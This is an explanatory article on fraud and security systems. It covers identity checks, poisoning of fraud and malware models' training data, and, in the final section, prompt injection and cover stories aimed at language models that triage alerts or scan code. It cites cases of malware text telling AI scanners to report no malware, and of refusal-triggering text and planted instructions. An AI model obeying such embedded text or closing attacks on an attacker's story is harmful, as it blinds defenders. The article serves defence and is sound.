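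| Document | Another forgery | Typing errors in the document number |
| Face | Another person, or a convincing false video | Twins, and errors by the face software |

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the US standard for online identity checks, recommends that companies try to recognise a device from its hardware and software, look for unusual numbers of applications in a short time, and check whether a postal address is a known virtual mailbox.

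Staff shouldn't link every pair of accounts that have something in common. If one customer shares a phone with a sister, who lives in the same apartment block as 200 other customers, the group soon includes thousands of strangers. Rare details, such as a bank account number, should count for much more than common ones.

### One man in 78 claims

Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey used stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to claim unemployment benefits from California during the pandemic. The state relied on ID.me to check claimants' identities. According to a federal agent's affidavit quoted in The Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022), Jaklitsch presented himself in the same way in at least 78 claims, regardless of the victim's age or sex. He submitted forged driving licences and photographs of himself in a curly wig. The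 state paid about 68 of the claims, losing more than $900,000.

If the forged licences carried his own photograph, each match between licence and selfie would have been correct. A clerk who reviewed one claim might have spotted the wig, but anyone who saw several claims side by side would have noticed that the same man appeared in all of them.

Prosecutors later found that the fraud was much larger. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. The prison sentence, announced in May 2023, also covers a separate small-business loan fraud.

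In January 2022, ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, used the case to defend what he called a "1 to Many" check. Besides matching each new selfie to the applicant's document, ID.me compared it with earlier applicants' selfies to find people who had registered under several names. Jaklitsch had registered more than 300 devices and phone numbers, so a search for shared phones might well have missed him. Hall said the selfie check was the only step that could protect the victims in such a case.

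The court papers weaken this claim. Bank records showed that at least 18 debit cards, in nine different names, had gone to Jaklitsch's apartment, so the address could also have linked the cases. ID.me may not have been able to see that link, because the bank and the state sent out the cards. Hall also said that the government would have lost at least $900,000 without the check, but according to the affidavit, it had already lost about that much.

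The dates also make it unclear whether the one-to-many check caught Jaklitsch. The Sacramento Bee reports that the investigation began in December 2020, after ID.me had identified him. But ID.me introduced the check in February 2021, according to CyberScoop's *Documents shed light on ID.me's messaging to states*. The company may have found him with an early trial of the check or by some other means. Either way, the scheme continued for about a year after investigators learned of it.

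### Objections to searching every face

Comparing one face with millions of others produces more errors than comparing it with one photograph. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in 10 million comparisons. The chance of at least one false match in a search is:

1 − (1 − chance of a false match per comparison)^(number of stored faces)

With 7 million stored faces, about half of all honest applicants would falsely match someone else's face. To keep false matches to one search in 1,000, the software could make only about one error in 7 billion comparisons. The operator can require a closer resemblance for a match, but the software will then miss more people who really did register twice.

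ID.me told Oregon officials in an email, quoted by CyberScoop, that one-to-many matching "introduces a higher probability of error". The company told Gizmodo that the check flagged fewer than 0.1% of users, who could still verify themselves in a video call. For 7 million people, this would mean up to 7,000 calls. The company didn't say how many flagged users were honest, which is needed to judge the check.

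A video call can be a heavy burden for someone who needs money for food. In a letter to ID.me, the House Oversight Committee (2022) cited reports that people in Colorado had waited up to ten hours for help with verification. It also cited a federal study in which face recognition misidentified African American and Asian women up to 100 times as often as white men. ID.me said its own tests had found no such difference but didn't publish them. A study by Oregon found that some groups, including Spanish speakers and African Americans, were less likely to use ID.me successfully, though officials couldn't say whether face recognition was the cause.

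Searches for shared devices can be unfair in a similar way. The House committee noted that some households share a computer for school, remote work and job hunting. An organisation that treats every shared device as suspicious will therefore inconvenience poorer families most.

The privacy objection is that people gave ID.me a selfie to prove who they were, and the company then used it in searches against other applicants. On 24 January 2022, ID.me (2022) publicly denied using one-to-many recognition, which it called "more complex and problematic". Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition* (2022) reported that Hall acknowledged the check two days later and apologised. The company had been running it for almost a year by then. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that the public had to take ID.me's word about accuracy because the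 company wasn't subject to transparency rules for government agencies.

The IRS soon changed its contract to end the one-to-many check and require ID.me to delete selfies. According to the House committee, the company could still keep biometric data it had marked as suspicious. A false match might therefore lead ID.me to keep an honest person's data longer.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) now permit one-to-many searches for duplicate applicants if the company first assesses the privacy risks and keeps false matches to at most one in 1,000 searches. That limit would still allow 1,000 false matches among a million applicants. A person must check any match before the company refuses an applicant, since the match could be a twin.

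In 2024 comments on a draft of these rules, ID.me argued that a duplicate-face check was the only effective way to stop one person from creating many false identities. The company sells such checks, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. But a criminal can avoid repeating a face by feeding the system a deepfake of each victim. ID.me admitted in the same comments that its staff, without special tools, missed more than half of the deepfakes they encountered in video calls.

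## Checking the training data and each new version of the model

When the issuer finds a new kind of fraud, it will want to retrain its model to catch that fraud. But recent payment data may contain false labels that attackers have planted, as well as frauds that nobody has reported yet. The issuer therefore has to check both the training data and the new version of the model before using that version to make any decisions.

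### How attackers get false examples in

Email users help to train a spam filter when they mark messages as spam or harmless, and spammers can open accounts and mark messages too. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. Google saw at least four of these large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports the spammers sent or whether any campaign succeeded, so the account is good evidence that attackers try this, but not that it works. In a laboratory, however, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless in 2008 by controlling 1% of its training messages.

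Security companies also learn from shared collections of malware, such as the files that people submit to VirusTotal. *Case Studies Page*, from an early version of MITRE's catalogue, describes how a team at the antivirus company McAfee investigated an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks people's files and demands payment. Somebody had used a tool called metame to rewrite the code of one sample repeatedly, then submitted the variants within a short time. Their code was 74% to 98% similar, and every file had the same compile time, the recorded time when the program was built. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus companies still classified them as that ransomware.

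The MITRE account gives no date for the incident, but it had happened by 31 March 2023, when AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, published its own record. According to the MITRE account, the variants poisoned the data used to recognise this ransomware. The account doesn't measure the effect on any model or give the submitter's motive.

Attackers can also trick an honest outsider into supplying the false label. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues hid tiny pieces of known malware, some under 100 bytes, inside harmless Android apps. These pieces did nothing when the app ran. The researchers uploaded 160 of the apps to VirusTotal, where every app was flagged, on average by 13 out of 62 antivirus products. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything, and no product flagged any of them. A model trained on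 these verdicts would learn to classify harmless apps as malicious. The company training it would struggle to see why, because the models in the study ignore the folder where the malware was hidden.

### Frauds that the model learns as genuine

The issuer's own missed frauds are harder to keep out of the training data than planted examples, because they get in without anyone planting them. The invented issuer labels a payment genuine if nobody disputes it within 30 days, so 800 of the 2,000 frauds missed in the month the model was deceived enter the training data as genuine.

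Those 800 are less than 0.1% of the month's approved payments, so they hardly affect the model overall, but they can determine how it treats one kind of payment. Suppose the attackers' 1,000 additional frauds closely resemble 4,000 genuine payments, so that a fifth of these 5,000 payments are fraudulent. The issuer normally blocks payments with more than about a 15% chance of fraud, so it would block all 5,000 if the model had learned from correct labels. The table shows what the new version learns instead, depending on how long the issuer waits before treating undisputed payments as genuine.

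| Waiting period | Missed frauds labelled genuine | Apparent fraud rate among the 5,000 payments | What the new version does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,400 | 6% | Approves them |
| 30 days | 800 | 12% | Approves them |
| 90 days | 200 | 18% | Blocks them |
| 120 days | 0 | 20% | Blocks them |

With a 30-day wait, retraining doesn't stop the fraud. Next month's data will contain the same mistake, so retraining again won't help unless the issuer also corrects the older labels as late complaints arrive.

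Waiting 90 days solves this problem but leaves the issuer with an outdated model. If only 1,000 genuine payments resembled the frauds, the apparent fraud rate after 30 days would already be 30%, and the new version would block payments like these. Waiting another 60 days would cost about $400,000 in missed fraud for no benefit. The issuer can't know in advance which case it faces. Banks also need time to test and approve a new version, and Solozobov notes that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer, including label delay.

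A better solution is to use recent labels but weight them. The issuer's reporting curve shows that 60% of reports arrive within 30 days, so each fraud reported by then can count as 1.67 frauds (1 ÷ 0.6). Each undisputed payment then counts as slightly less than one. The 600 early reports represent 1,000 frauds, and the new version learns the correct rate of 20%. This fails if attackers choose victims who report late. If customers report only 200 of the additional frauds within 30 days, the weighted rate is less than 7%, and the new version will approve these payments.

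### Recording and comparing the sources

To check training data, the issuer first has to know where the data came from. Its decision records already contain much of this information for its own payments. When it buys data, it has to ask who supplied each example, when and through which account or feed they supplied it, and how they decided on the label.

With these records, the issuer can see whether a few sources supply too much of the data. Bursztein recommends limiting the number of examples that any one user can contribute. Suppose a gang makes 50 unusual payments from each of its 200 accounts and disputes none of them. That adds 10,000 false examples of harmless behaviour to the training data. If the issuer uses at most 10 payments per account, the gang can add only 2,000, and it would need 1,000 accounts to add 10,000. When an attacker has many accounts, it can help to search for other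 details that the examples share, as identical compile times did in the VirusTotal case.

A source that supplies many false labels may have an unusual fraud rate. Suppose the issuer buys 20,000 labelled payments from each of ten partners, and an average batch contains 100 frauds. That number typically varies by about 10 by chance, so a batch with only 40 frauds is worth investigating. The reason may be innocent, for example if the partner has started to handle payments for train tickets, so it is best to compare each source with its own past batches and with other sources that handle similar payments.

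Small changes pass this check. If an attacker relabels 20 frauds as genuine, the batch still contains 80 labelled frauds, and there is about a 20% chance that at least one of ten honest partners would supply that few. An attacker could also relabel 50 frauds as genuine and 50 genuine payments as fraud, which would leave the fraud rate unchanged. To find such swaps, investigators have to check a random sample of each partner's labels.

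Insiders could also tamper with the training data. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, many employees, consultants and contractors can often change this data with little oversight. The article suggests running the model on these people and looking for unusually favourable results. A card issuer, for example, could check whether its fraud model gives surprisingly low scores to any employee's unusual payments.

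### Testing the new version on a trusted set

A trusted set is a fixed collection of past cases with carefully confirmed labels. The issuer never uses these cases for training. Bursztein calls the set a "golden dataset" and recommends releasing a new version of the model only if it handles the set accurately. The issuer can build one from its investigators' cases and random audits.

The overall result on this set isn't enough. Suppose the set contains 5,000 frauds, and the old and new versions each catch 4,000 of them:

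| | Old version catches | Old version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **New version catches** | 3,850 | 150 |
| **New version misses** | 150 | 850 |

Both versions catch 80% of the frauds in the set, but the new one misses 150 that the old one caught and catches 150 that the old one missed. The issuer should list every decision that changed and look for a pattern. If 120 of the 150 newly missed frauds were at online electronics shops, which account for only a tenth of the frauds in the set, something in the new data has probably made the model less likely to flag purchases at those shops. Some changes are normal, because training usually involves random choices. To learn how many to expect, the issuer can train two versions on the same data and count the decisions that differ.

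A trusted set is good at revealing widespread damage. When Lan and colleagues labeled 328 harmless apps (about 1% of their training data) as malicious, the share of malware that one neural network detected fell from 55% to 43% at their strictest setting.

Targeted poisoning is much harder to detect. The same researchers tried to make malware detectors flag one harmless app, TikTok. They added five simulated, slightly altered copies of it, labeled "malicious", to about 33,000 training examples. When set to flag 1% of harmless apps, all five models they tested flagged the real TikTok in at least 80% of runs. The most accurate model's detection rate fell only from 96.6% to 96.5%. At the stricter setting of 0.1%, the five copies had no effect on two of the models. These results are for malware detectors, and poisoning a card-payment model might take more or fewer false examples.

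If TikTok is in the trusted set, the list of changed decisions will include it. The issuer should therefore include the cases attackers would most like to change, such as fraud at shops whose goods are easy to resell.

A trigger is a rare pattern that an attacker teaches the model to treat as a sign of a particular answer. For example, the model might approve any payment that combines a certain amount, phone model and type of shop. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that such a model can remain very accurate on ordinary test data. If one payment in 100,000 contains the trigger by chance, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the 5,000 frauds in the trusted set contains it. A set ten times as large would still miss the trigger about 60% of the time.

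Slow poisoning can also go undetected. Suppose the issuer rejects a new version if the share of fraud it catches is at least 2 percentage points lower than the previous version's. An attacker who lowers that share by 1 point a month never triggers a rejection, but after a year the model catches 68% of frauds instead of 80%. The issuer can detect the decline by also comparing each version with one from a year earlier. It has to add new frauds to the test set from time to time, and should report results on the old and new cases separately so that the additions don't hide a decline.

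### Retraining without one source at a time

The list of changed decisions shows what the new version does differently but not which data caused the changes. To find out, the issuer can retrain the model without one data source and see whether the changes disappear. The table shows invented results of this test for the 120 newly missed frauds at electronics shops.

| Examples left out | Frauds caught again, out of 120 |
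|---|---|
| Payments that investigators labelled | 4 |
| Payments that customers disputed | 2 |
| Payments bought from partners | 6 |
| Undisputed payments from accounts over a year old | 9 |
| Undisputed payments from newer accounts | 111 |
| A random sample, as large as the group above | 5 |

The last row is a control, because training on less data changes some decisions whichever payments the issuer removes. Removing a random sample of the same size restores the detection of only five frauds, so the false examples are very likely among the undisputed payments from newer accounts. Staff can look there for a gang's test payments or for frauds that nobody has reported.

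This check can fail if the attacker spreads false examples over several sources, because leaving out one may not remove enough of them. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Goel and colleagues in which removing a random half of the altered images didn't stop a simple attack, although removing all of them did. The issuer could also leave out each pair of sources in turn, which would take 10 more training runs with five sources and 190 with twenty.

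O'Reilly describes a finer-grained version called Reject on Negative Impact, which drops individual examples that make the model less accurate. It isn't much use against targeted poisoning, because the poisoned examples hardly change overall accuracy.

Other automatic filters remove examples that look suspicious, but they can do more harm than the attack. Lan and colleagues tried one that compares each app's label with the labels of the most similar apps. The false copies of TikTok were so alike that the filter compared them with one another and found that their labels agreed. In one test with 100 copies, the filter didn't stop the attack at all, and it reduced the share of malware caught from 85% to 68%. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested defences for models that predict a number, such as a price. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of these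 defences made the predictions worse than having no defence.

Filtering can fail even when the defender knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend auditing the trained model as well.

### Running both versions on live payments

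Before release, the issuer can let the new version score live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. Google calls this a "dark launch", and Solozobov describes it as standard practice at large payment processors. A dark launch tests the new version on current payments, including kinds of fraud too recent to be in the trusted set.

Suppose the old version blocks 2,333 payments in a week and the new one would block 2,293. The difference is less than 2% and looks harmless. But the two versions disagree on 400 payments, and the issuer phones all of those customers:

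| | Payments | Frauds | Genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old version blocks | 220 | 90 | 130 |
| Only the new version blocks | 180 | 30 | 150 |

The new version would miss 60 more frauds a week, at a cost of $12,000, and would also wrongly block 20 more genuine payments, so the issuer should not release it. The calls cost $2,000, far less than a random audit of 9,000 payments, because they cover only the payments on which the two versions disagree. Payments on which the versions agree don't affect which one is better. But leaving those payments out means the calls can't reveal frauds that both versions miss.

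This test misses two kinds of poisoning. The first is false examples that the old version also learned from, which lead both versions to approve the same frauds. The second is a planted trigger that the attacker doesn't use until after the release. Extending the trial makes waiting a little harder, but each extra week costs about $47,000 if a deception is under way that the new version would stop. The issuer should keep the old version ready after the release so it can switch back within minutes.

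### Tracing a wrong decision back to its examples

If a poisoned model does get through, the first sign may be a single fraud that it should obviously have caught. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to start from one such decision and find the training examples responsible. Their method works on neural networks:

1. For each training example, estimate how forgetting it would change the model's internal settings.
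2. Divide the examples into two groups according to these effects.
3. Adjust a copy of the model so that it forgets one group, then repeat the wrong decision.
4. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, that group is innocent, so discard it. If not, try the other group.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no group can be discarded.

The fourth step works because innocent examples don't support the attacker's answer. In one of the image tests, the original model gave the wrong answer a probability of roughly 91%. The probability rose to about 98% after the model forgot an innocent group of examples but fell to about 0.1% after it forgot the poisoned group.

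Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong decisions for each. Its lowest precision and recall in identifying poisoned examples were 98.4% and 96.8%. On 600,000 files used to train a malware detector, precision was 99.2%, recall was 98.2% and the search took about an hour. An older defence that the researchers adapted for comparison had a precision of only 2.1% on the same malware attack.

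Attackers could make tracing harder, but doing so mostly weakened their own attack. In one test, adding 10,000 examples designed to blur the boundary between clean and poisoned data reduced tracing precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

The method can also help distinguish poisoning from evasion. Evasion depends on many details of the model, so forgetting either group tends to change the wrong answer. If the first division produces no innocent group, the method rules out poisoning as the cause. It did so correctly in all 2,000 evasion cases and all 500 ordinary errors that the researchers tried.

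A card issuer may get worse results than these. In the tests with false labels, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, several hundred times the share that Lan and colleagues needed to make the detectors flag TikTok. Also, many fraud models are collections of decision trees, and the first step doesn't apply to them directly. An issuer with such a model would have to retrain it repeatedly, leaving out one data source each time, which is slower and less precise.

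Tracing can identify the training examples that caused a wrong decision, but it can't show who is responsible for them. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might design a wrong decision so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result and point out that nobody can assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from.

Later researchers have looked for methods that need less information or suit other models. Li and colleagues' Delta-Influence also starts from one wrong decision. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer. These are unreliable for neural networks when used alone, and Shan and colleagues found that they had less than 69% precision and recall even on a simple attack. Delta-Influence therefore blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, gives it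 a random label and calculates the influences again. The influence of poisoned examples falls almost every time, while that of clean examples shows no clear trend. In tests on three image attacks, with between 0.25% and 1% of the training images poisoned, removing the examples Delta-Influence found worked better than removing those found by five other methods. An issuer would have to work out an equivalent of blurring for payments.

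Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, argue that grouping examples doesn't work well for models that complete computer code, because attackers make the poisoned code look harmless. Their method, CodeTracer, uses a language model to describe what is unsafe in the bad code, then retrieves similar training files and checks each for the same fault. They tested it with as few as 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones and report high accuracy against ten attacks. Unlike unsafe code, a fraud score of 0.03 contains almost no clues about the training examples that led to it, so the issuer would have to search for training payments with features similar to those of the scored payment.

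Several banks might also use federated learning, which lets them train a model together without sharing their customers' data. No bank can then inspect the others' training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for tracing a wrong decision back to the participant that caused it.

### Whether removing the examples restores the model

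If the issuer finds every false example and trains a new model without them, the attack usually stops working. *TraceGuard* (2026) did this for three attacks on models that combine images and text, and the attacks then succeeded 1.3%, 0.06% and 5.6% of the time.

Retraining a large model can be expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust the existing model to remove the effect of chosen examples but are less dependable than retraining. *Position* (2026) cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning often failed to remove the attack even though the researchers knew every poisoned example. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods quickly get worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. *MUBox* (2025) found that some methods kept the model accurate on ordinary images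 but left the effect of the false labels almost untouched, so a good score on a trusted set doesn't prove that unlearning worked. A card-payment model is usually small enough to retrain from scratch, and the issuer should do that.

The issuer shouldn't delete the 800 missed frauds that entered the training data labelled as genuine, though. Customers have reported all of them by day 120, so the issuer can correct the labels and use them as examples of the new fraud. It does have to delete the payments that a gang made from its own accounts, because nobody will ever dispute them.

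Tracing with a recall of 96.8% would miss 32 of every 1,000 false examples, and those may be enough to keep the attack working. Shan and colleagues found that the poisoned examples their method missed in one test had contributed little to the attack, but they didn't test whether such examples could sustain an attack on their own. In another case, five false examples were enough to make several malware detectors flag TikTok as malware. After retraining, the issuer should therefore run the original fraud and similar ones through the new version. If it still approves them, either some false examples remain or the fraud was evasion, which cleaning the training data can't fix.

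## When the security system is a language model

An attacker can deceive a large language model without altering its training data, because the attacker often writes part of what the model reads. Many organisations now use these models to sort security alerts, judge suspicious emails and check code for malware. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that a language model at the software company Datadog reviews nearly 10,000 proposed code changes a week and classes each as harmless or malicious.

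Language models are useful because they can handle evidence that doesn't fit into a fixed set of features. Suppose the invented issuer uses one to sort alerts about customers' accounts. If a customer wants to register a new phone and explains why, the language model, unlike the payment model, can take the explanation into account, but a thief can also write such an explanation.

### Evidence that the attacker writes

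Security logs contain a lot of text from outsiders. When someone visits a website, the site may record the page address they requested, the username they typed and the name their browser sent. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker can choose all of these, and that the defender's logging then delivers them to the model. One web request can therefore contain both the attack and a message to the model that will evaluate it.

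Such a message can be an instruction, for example to class the alert as harmless. This is indirect prompt injection. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix it properly and can only make it less likely or less harmful (Help Net Security, *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026).

The message can also be a cover story, which contains no instruction but makes the activity sound legitimate. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that fixed instructions rarely worked on two Gemini models, but that cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a program for an urgent repair, worked much better. Telling the model to treat all evidence as data doesn't prevent this, because the model can treat a false statement as data and still believe it.

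### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 containing text meant for AI tools to read. The earliest kind was a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, with a comment claiming that the script only generated prime numbers. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) reports that at least four other attackers later copied the comment word for word. In Talos's tests, the best techniques influenced the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time.

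In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished malicious program to VirusTotal. Analysts found that it contained a passage telling AI models to forget their instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that the passage failed against the two OpenAI models tested, both of which continued their analysis.

Attackers have also put such text into packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Koi Security found one that stole passwords and keys from developers' computers and included a sentence meant to convince AI scanners that the code was legitimate. Koi's scanner flagged the package because it searches for such text. Koi doesn't know whether the sentence fooled any tool. The package had 18,988 downloads by December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), but that doesn't show that the sentence worked.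 npm had left the package online even after a conventional scanner flagged an earlier version in February 2024.

Another npm package, which the security company JFrog analysed in June 2026, was designed to stop the scanner from answering. It began with text about weapons, meant to trigger the safety filters that AI companies put around their models. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Claude's filter blocked the analysis every time and Gemini's blocked it in one of two setups, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen identified the malware. This method works only if the scanning system treats a missing answer as a pass. Ordinary checks could still catch the package, because it ran a program during installation although it was supposed to contain only type definitions.

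The clearest successful attack is described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A Russian-speaking criminal placed malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and used them to extract the credentials stored there. These included keys to several companies' AI models, which the criminal then used for further attacks. The criminal later targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. Anthropic's investigators discovered the operation while looking for misuse of Claude. They don't mention any alarm at the vendor.

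Datadog noticed an attack much sooner. On 27 February 2026 an AI agent called hackerbot-claw proposed a malicious change to one of its public projects, and the company's code-review model raised an alert 33 seconds later. By then the attacker's command had already run, though it failed. A second attempt added a harmless change to the project but couldn't reach the main code. The agent also filed two false bug reports with instructions for the model that assigns reports to teams. The instructions were to relabel every open report and to edit a file listing who is responsible for the code. Hamsen and colleagues checked the job's output and found that the model had not followed them. In another project, the agent replaced the configuration file of an AI code reviewer, which detected and refused the new instructions within 82 seconds, according to Pillar Security.

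### Testing a verdict by removing text

The defender can test whether an attacker's text decided a verdict by running the model again without that text. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence for AI agents, uses the same principle, called leave-one-out. It removes one piece of the input and measures how much the output changes.

Suppose the issuer's language model receives this alert:

| Field | Who supplies it | Content |
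|---|---|---|
| Request | The issuer's app | Register a new phone on a customer's account |
| Password | The login system | Reset four minutes earlier |
| Phone | The device database | Already registered on 12 other accounts |
| Explanation | Whoever made the request | The old phone broke, and a branch employee has already checked the customer's identity |

The last field is the only one a thief could have written freely, so the issuer replaces its contents with the words "explanation withheld" and runs the original and the edited version five times each.

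| Version | Runs with the verdict "harmless" | Runs with the verdict "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete alert | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation removed | 1 | 4 |

Under the issuer's rule, an investigator must decide the case when the complete alert gets "harmless" at least three more times than the shortened one. Otherwise, the majority verdict on the complete alert stands. Here the difference is four, so an investigator checks the branch's records and finds no visit.

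Repeated runs prevent many false alarms. Suppose the model calls another customer's alert harmless 90% of the time, with or without the customer's explanation. A single run of each version would give "harmless" with the explanation and "suspicious" without it 9% of the time. The rule with five runs would send this alert to an investigator about 0.5% of the time. If the model called the alert harmless half the time, the five-run rule would send it to an investigator about 5% of the time.

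The issuer has to test only the alerts that the model would close. The nine additional runs cost about 8 cents at 0.9 cents a call, the highest price in Canale's tests, compared with $5 for phoning a customer.

A changed verdict shows that the explanation influenced the model, but the explanation may still be true, since an honest customer with a broken phone could produce the same result. The investigator has to check the claim against records the thief can't alter, such as the branch's. If those records are reliable, a program can make the check before the model sees the alert.

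The removal test works less well when the attack and the message are in the same field. In their experiments, Pandey and Bhujang added messages to fields that could also contain the attack. Removing the whole field might make both versions look harmless, so a conventional program should first extract any signs of attack and store them separately. Emails are even harder to test because nearly all the evidence is text from the sender. The defender can remove one sentence at a time, but if three sentences support the same story, removing any one may not change the result.

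Program code is easier, since a computer ignores the comments in it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) recommends removing all comments before a language model analyses a script. The company had found scripts with thousands of lines of reassuring notices to AI reviewers while investigating a surge in programs that disguise internet traffic. But removing comments doesn't help if the attacker hides a few malicious lines in a huge file. In Cloudflare's tests, seven models detected an average of only 18% of malicious scripts larger than 3 megabytes, even without added comments.

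### Other signs of deception

A "harmless" verdict is suspicious if the model can't support it with facts the attacker didn't write. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields behind such a verdict. A simple program can then check the citations. If the issuer's model cites only the customer's explanation, or describes a phone as new to the bank when it is registered on 12 other accounts, the alert should go to an investigator.

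Correct citations don't guarantee a correct verdict. In Canale's tests, the models never cited an event that wasn't in the evidence, and when an alert showed a real attack, more than half of the events they cited were part of it. They still closed between a third and a half of those alerts.

Summaries need closer checking than verdicts because they can mislead by leaving something out. Pandey and Bhujang added forged formatting to malicious log entries to make it look as if the evidence had ended and a harmless conclusion followed. In 96% of cases the summary omitted the attack, played it down or accepted the false conclusion, but it never contained an explicit "harmless" label, so a monitor that searched only for that label would have found nothing.

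Disagreement with a conventional detector is another useful sign, because a cover story can't change the payment model's score. If that model scores a payment at 0.91 and the language model classifies the same payment as harmless, a person should decide. In one system, Canale set a fixed policy that sent alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 straight to analysts, and the language model couldn't close them.

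Actions outside the model's task are the easiest sign to check. A model that sorts alerts doesn't need to read passwords, edit files or contact an outside address, so the issuer can block these actions and raise an alarm when the model attempts one. Agents with wider permissions are more dangerous. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* describes a demonstration by the AI Now Institute in which text in a software library led AI agents reviewing the library's security to run a malicious program.

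The issuer should treat a refusal as a missing result and send the item to another detector or a person. The issuer can also include cover stories and text that triggers refusals in its planted tests.

### What to log and how to read it

A record of only "harmless" and a confidence of 0.9 isn't enough to investigate a language model's decision. Biasini, a Cisco Talos researcher interviewed in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, recommends capturing prompts and responses so that an organisation can later see what someone did to the model and how it responded. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so a US bank has to decide the details itself. The table gives a reasonable minimum.

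| What to store | Later question |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, exactly as sent, with the source of each part | What did the model receive, and which parts could an attacker have written? |
| Documents that the system retrieved for the model | Did the false statement come from a document instead of the alert? |
| Tool calls and their results | Did the model read, change or send anything outside its task? |
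| Exact model version and settings | Had the provider or the issuer changed the model? |
| The complete answer, including any refusal or filter message | Did the model reach a verdict at all? |

The original evidence can't replace a record of the prompt, because the system may have shortened the evidence. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of its 100 test scripts to fit the models' limits. Even a record of the full prompt may be incomplete. Cloudflare notes that many providers process requests before they reach the model and answers before returning them, and the customer can't log those steps.

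The stored prompt still contains the attacker's message. If an investigator asks another language model to summarise the log, the message may influence that model too. The issuer should therefore mark which text in the log came from outsiders and apply the same tests to the summary.

Running a stored prompt again may produce a different answer. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature zero, it should always pick the most likely piece. But tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else the provider's computers are processing, may change which piece ranks first when two are nearly tied, and that can change the rest of the answer. When Canale repeated a run at temperature zero, all 169 verdicts were the same, but Gemini 4 with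 reasoning switched on didn't always give the same answer at that setting.

An investigator therefore can't expect an exact match, as they could with the payment model's stored score of 0.35. A better test is to run the stored prompt 20 times and count the verdicts. If the recorded verdict never appears, its probability on any one run is very likely below 14%, and the investigator should look for a changed model or an incomplete record.

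The model's written explanation is generated text, not a record of how it reached its verdict, and the attacker's message may have shaped it too. A model that accepts a cover story can give a sensible-looking explanation based on that story. *AttriGuard* (2026), another defence for AI agents, tests what caused an action and ignores how plausible the justification sounds, because an attacker can easily manipulate plausibility.

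The same caution applies to reassuring explanations. Datadog's evidence that its model ignored the false bug reports includes the model's statements that it had ignored them. A list of tool calls showing that the model relabelled no reports and edited no files would be stronger evidence.

A model's stated confidence can be uninformative. Canale let models close an alert only if they gave a confidence of at least 0.9. The small models Canale had trained gave 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number, so the rule never prevented them from closing an alert.

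### How well alert sorting works under attack

The most detailed recent measurements come from Canale's simulation of a company with 200 employees and 35 kinds of log. Conventional detectors raised the alerts, and a language model decided which ones to close. The table shows the results before anyone tried to deceive the model.

| | Detectors alone | With Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | With Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
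| False alarms a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Attacks that analysts could still see | 39 | 22 | 27 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also hid 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. Canale then had another model write cover stories and try again after seeing each verdict. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without a cover story and about 34 after up to eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without one and about 8 after a single attempt, and three more attempts made no difference.

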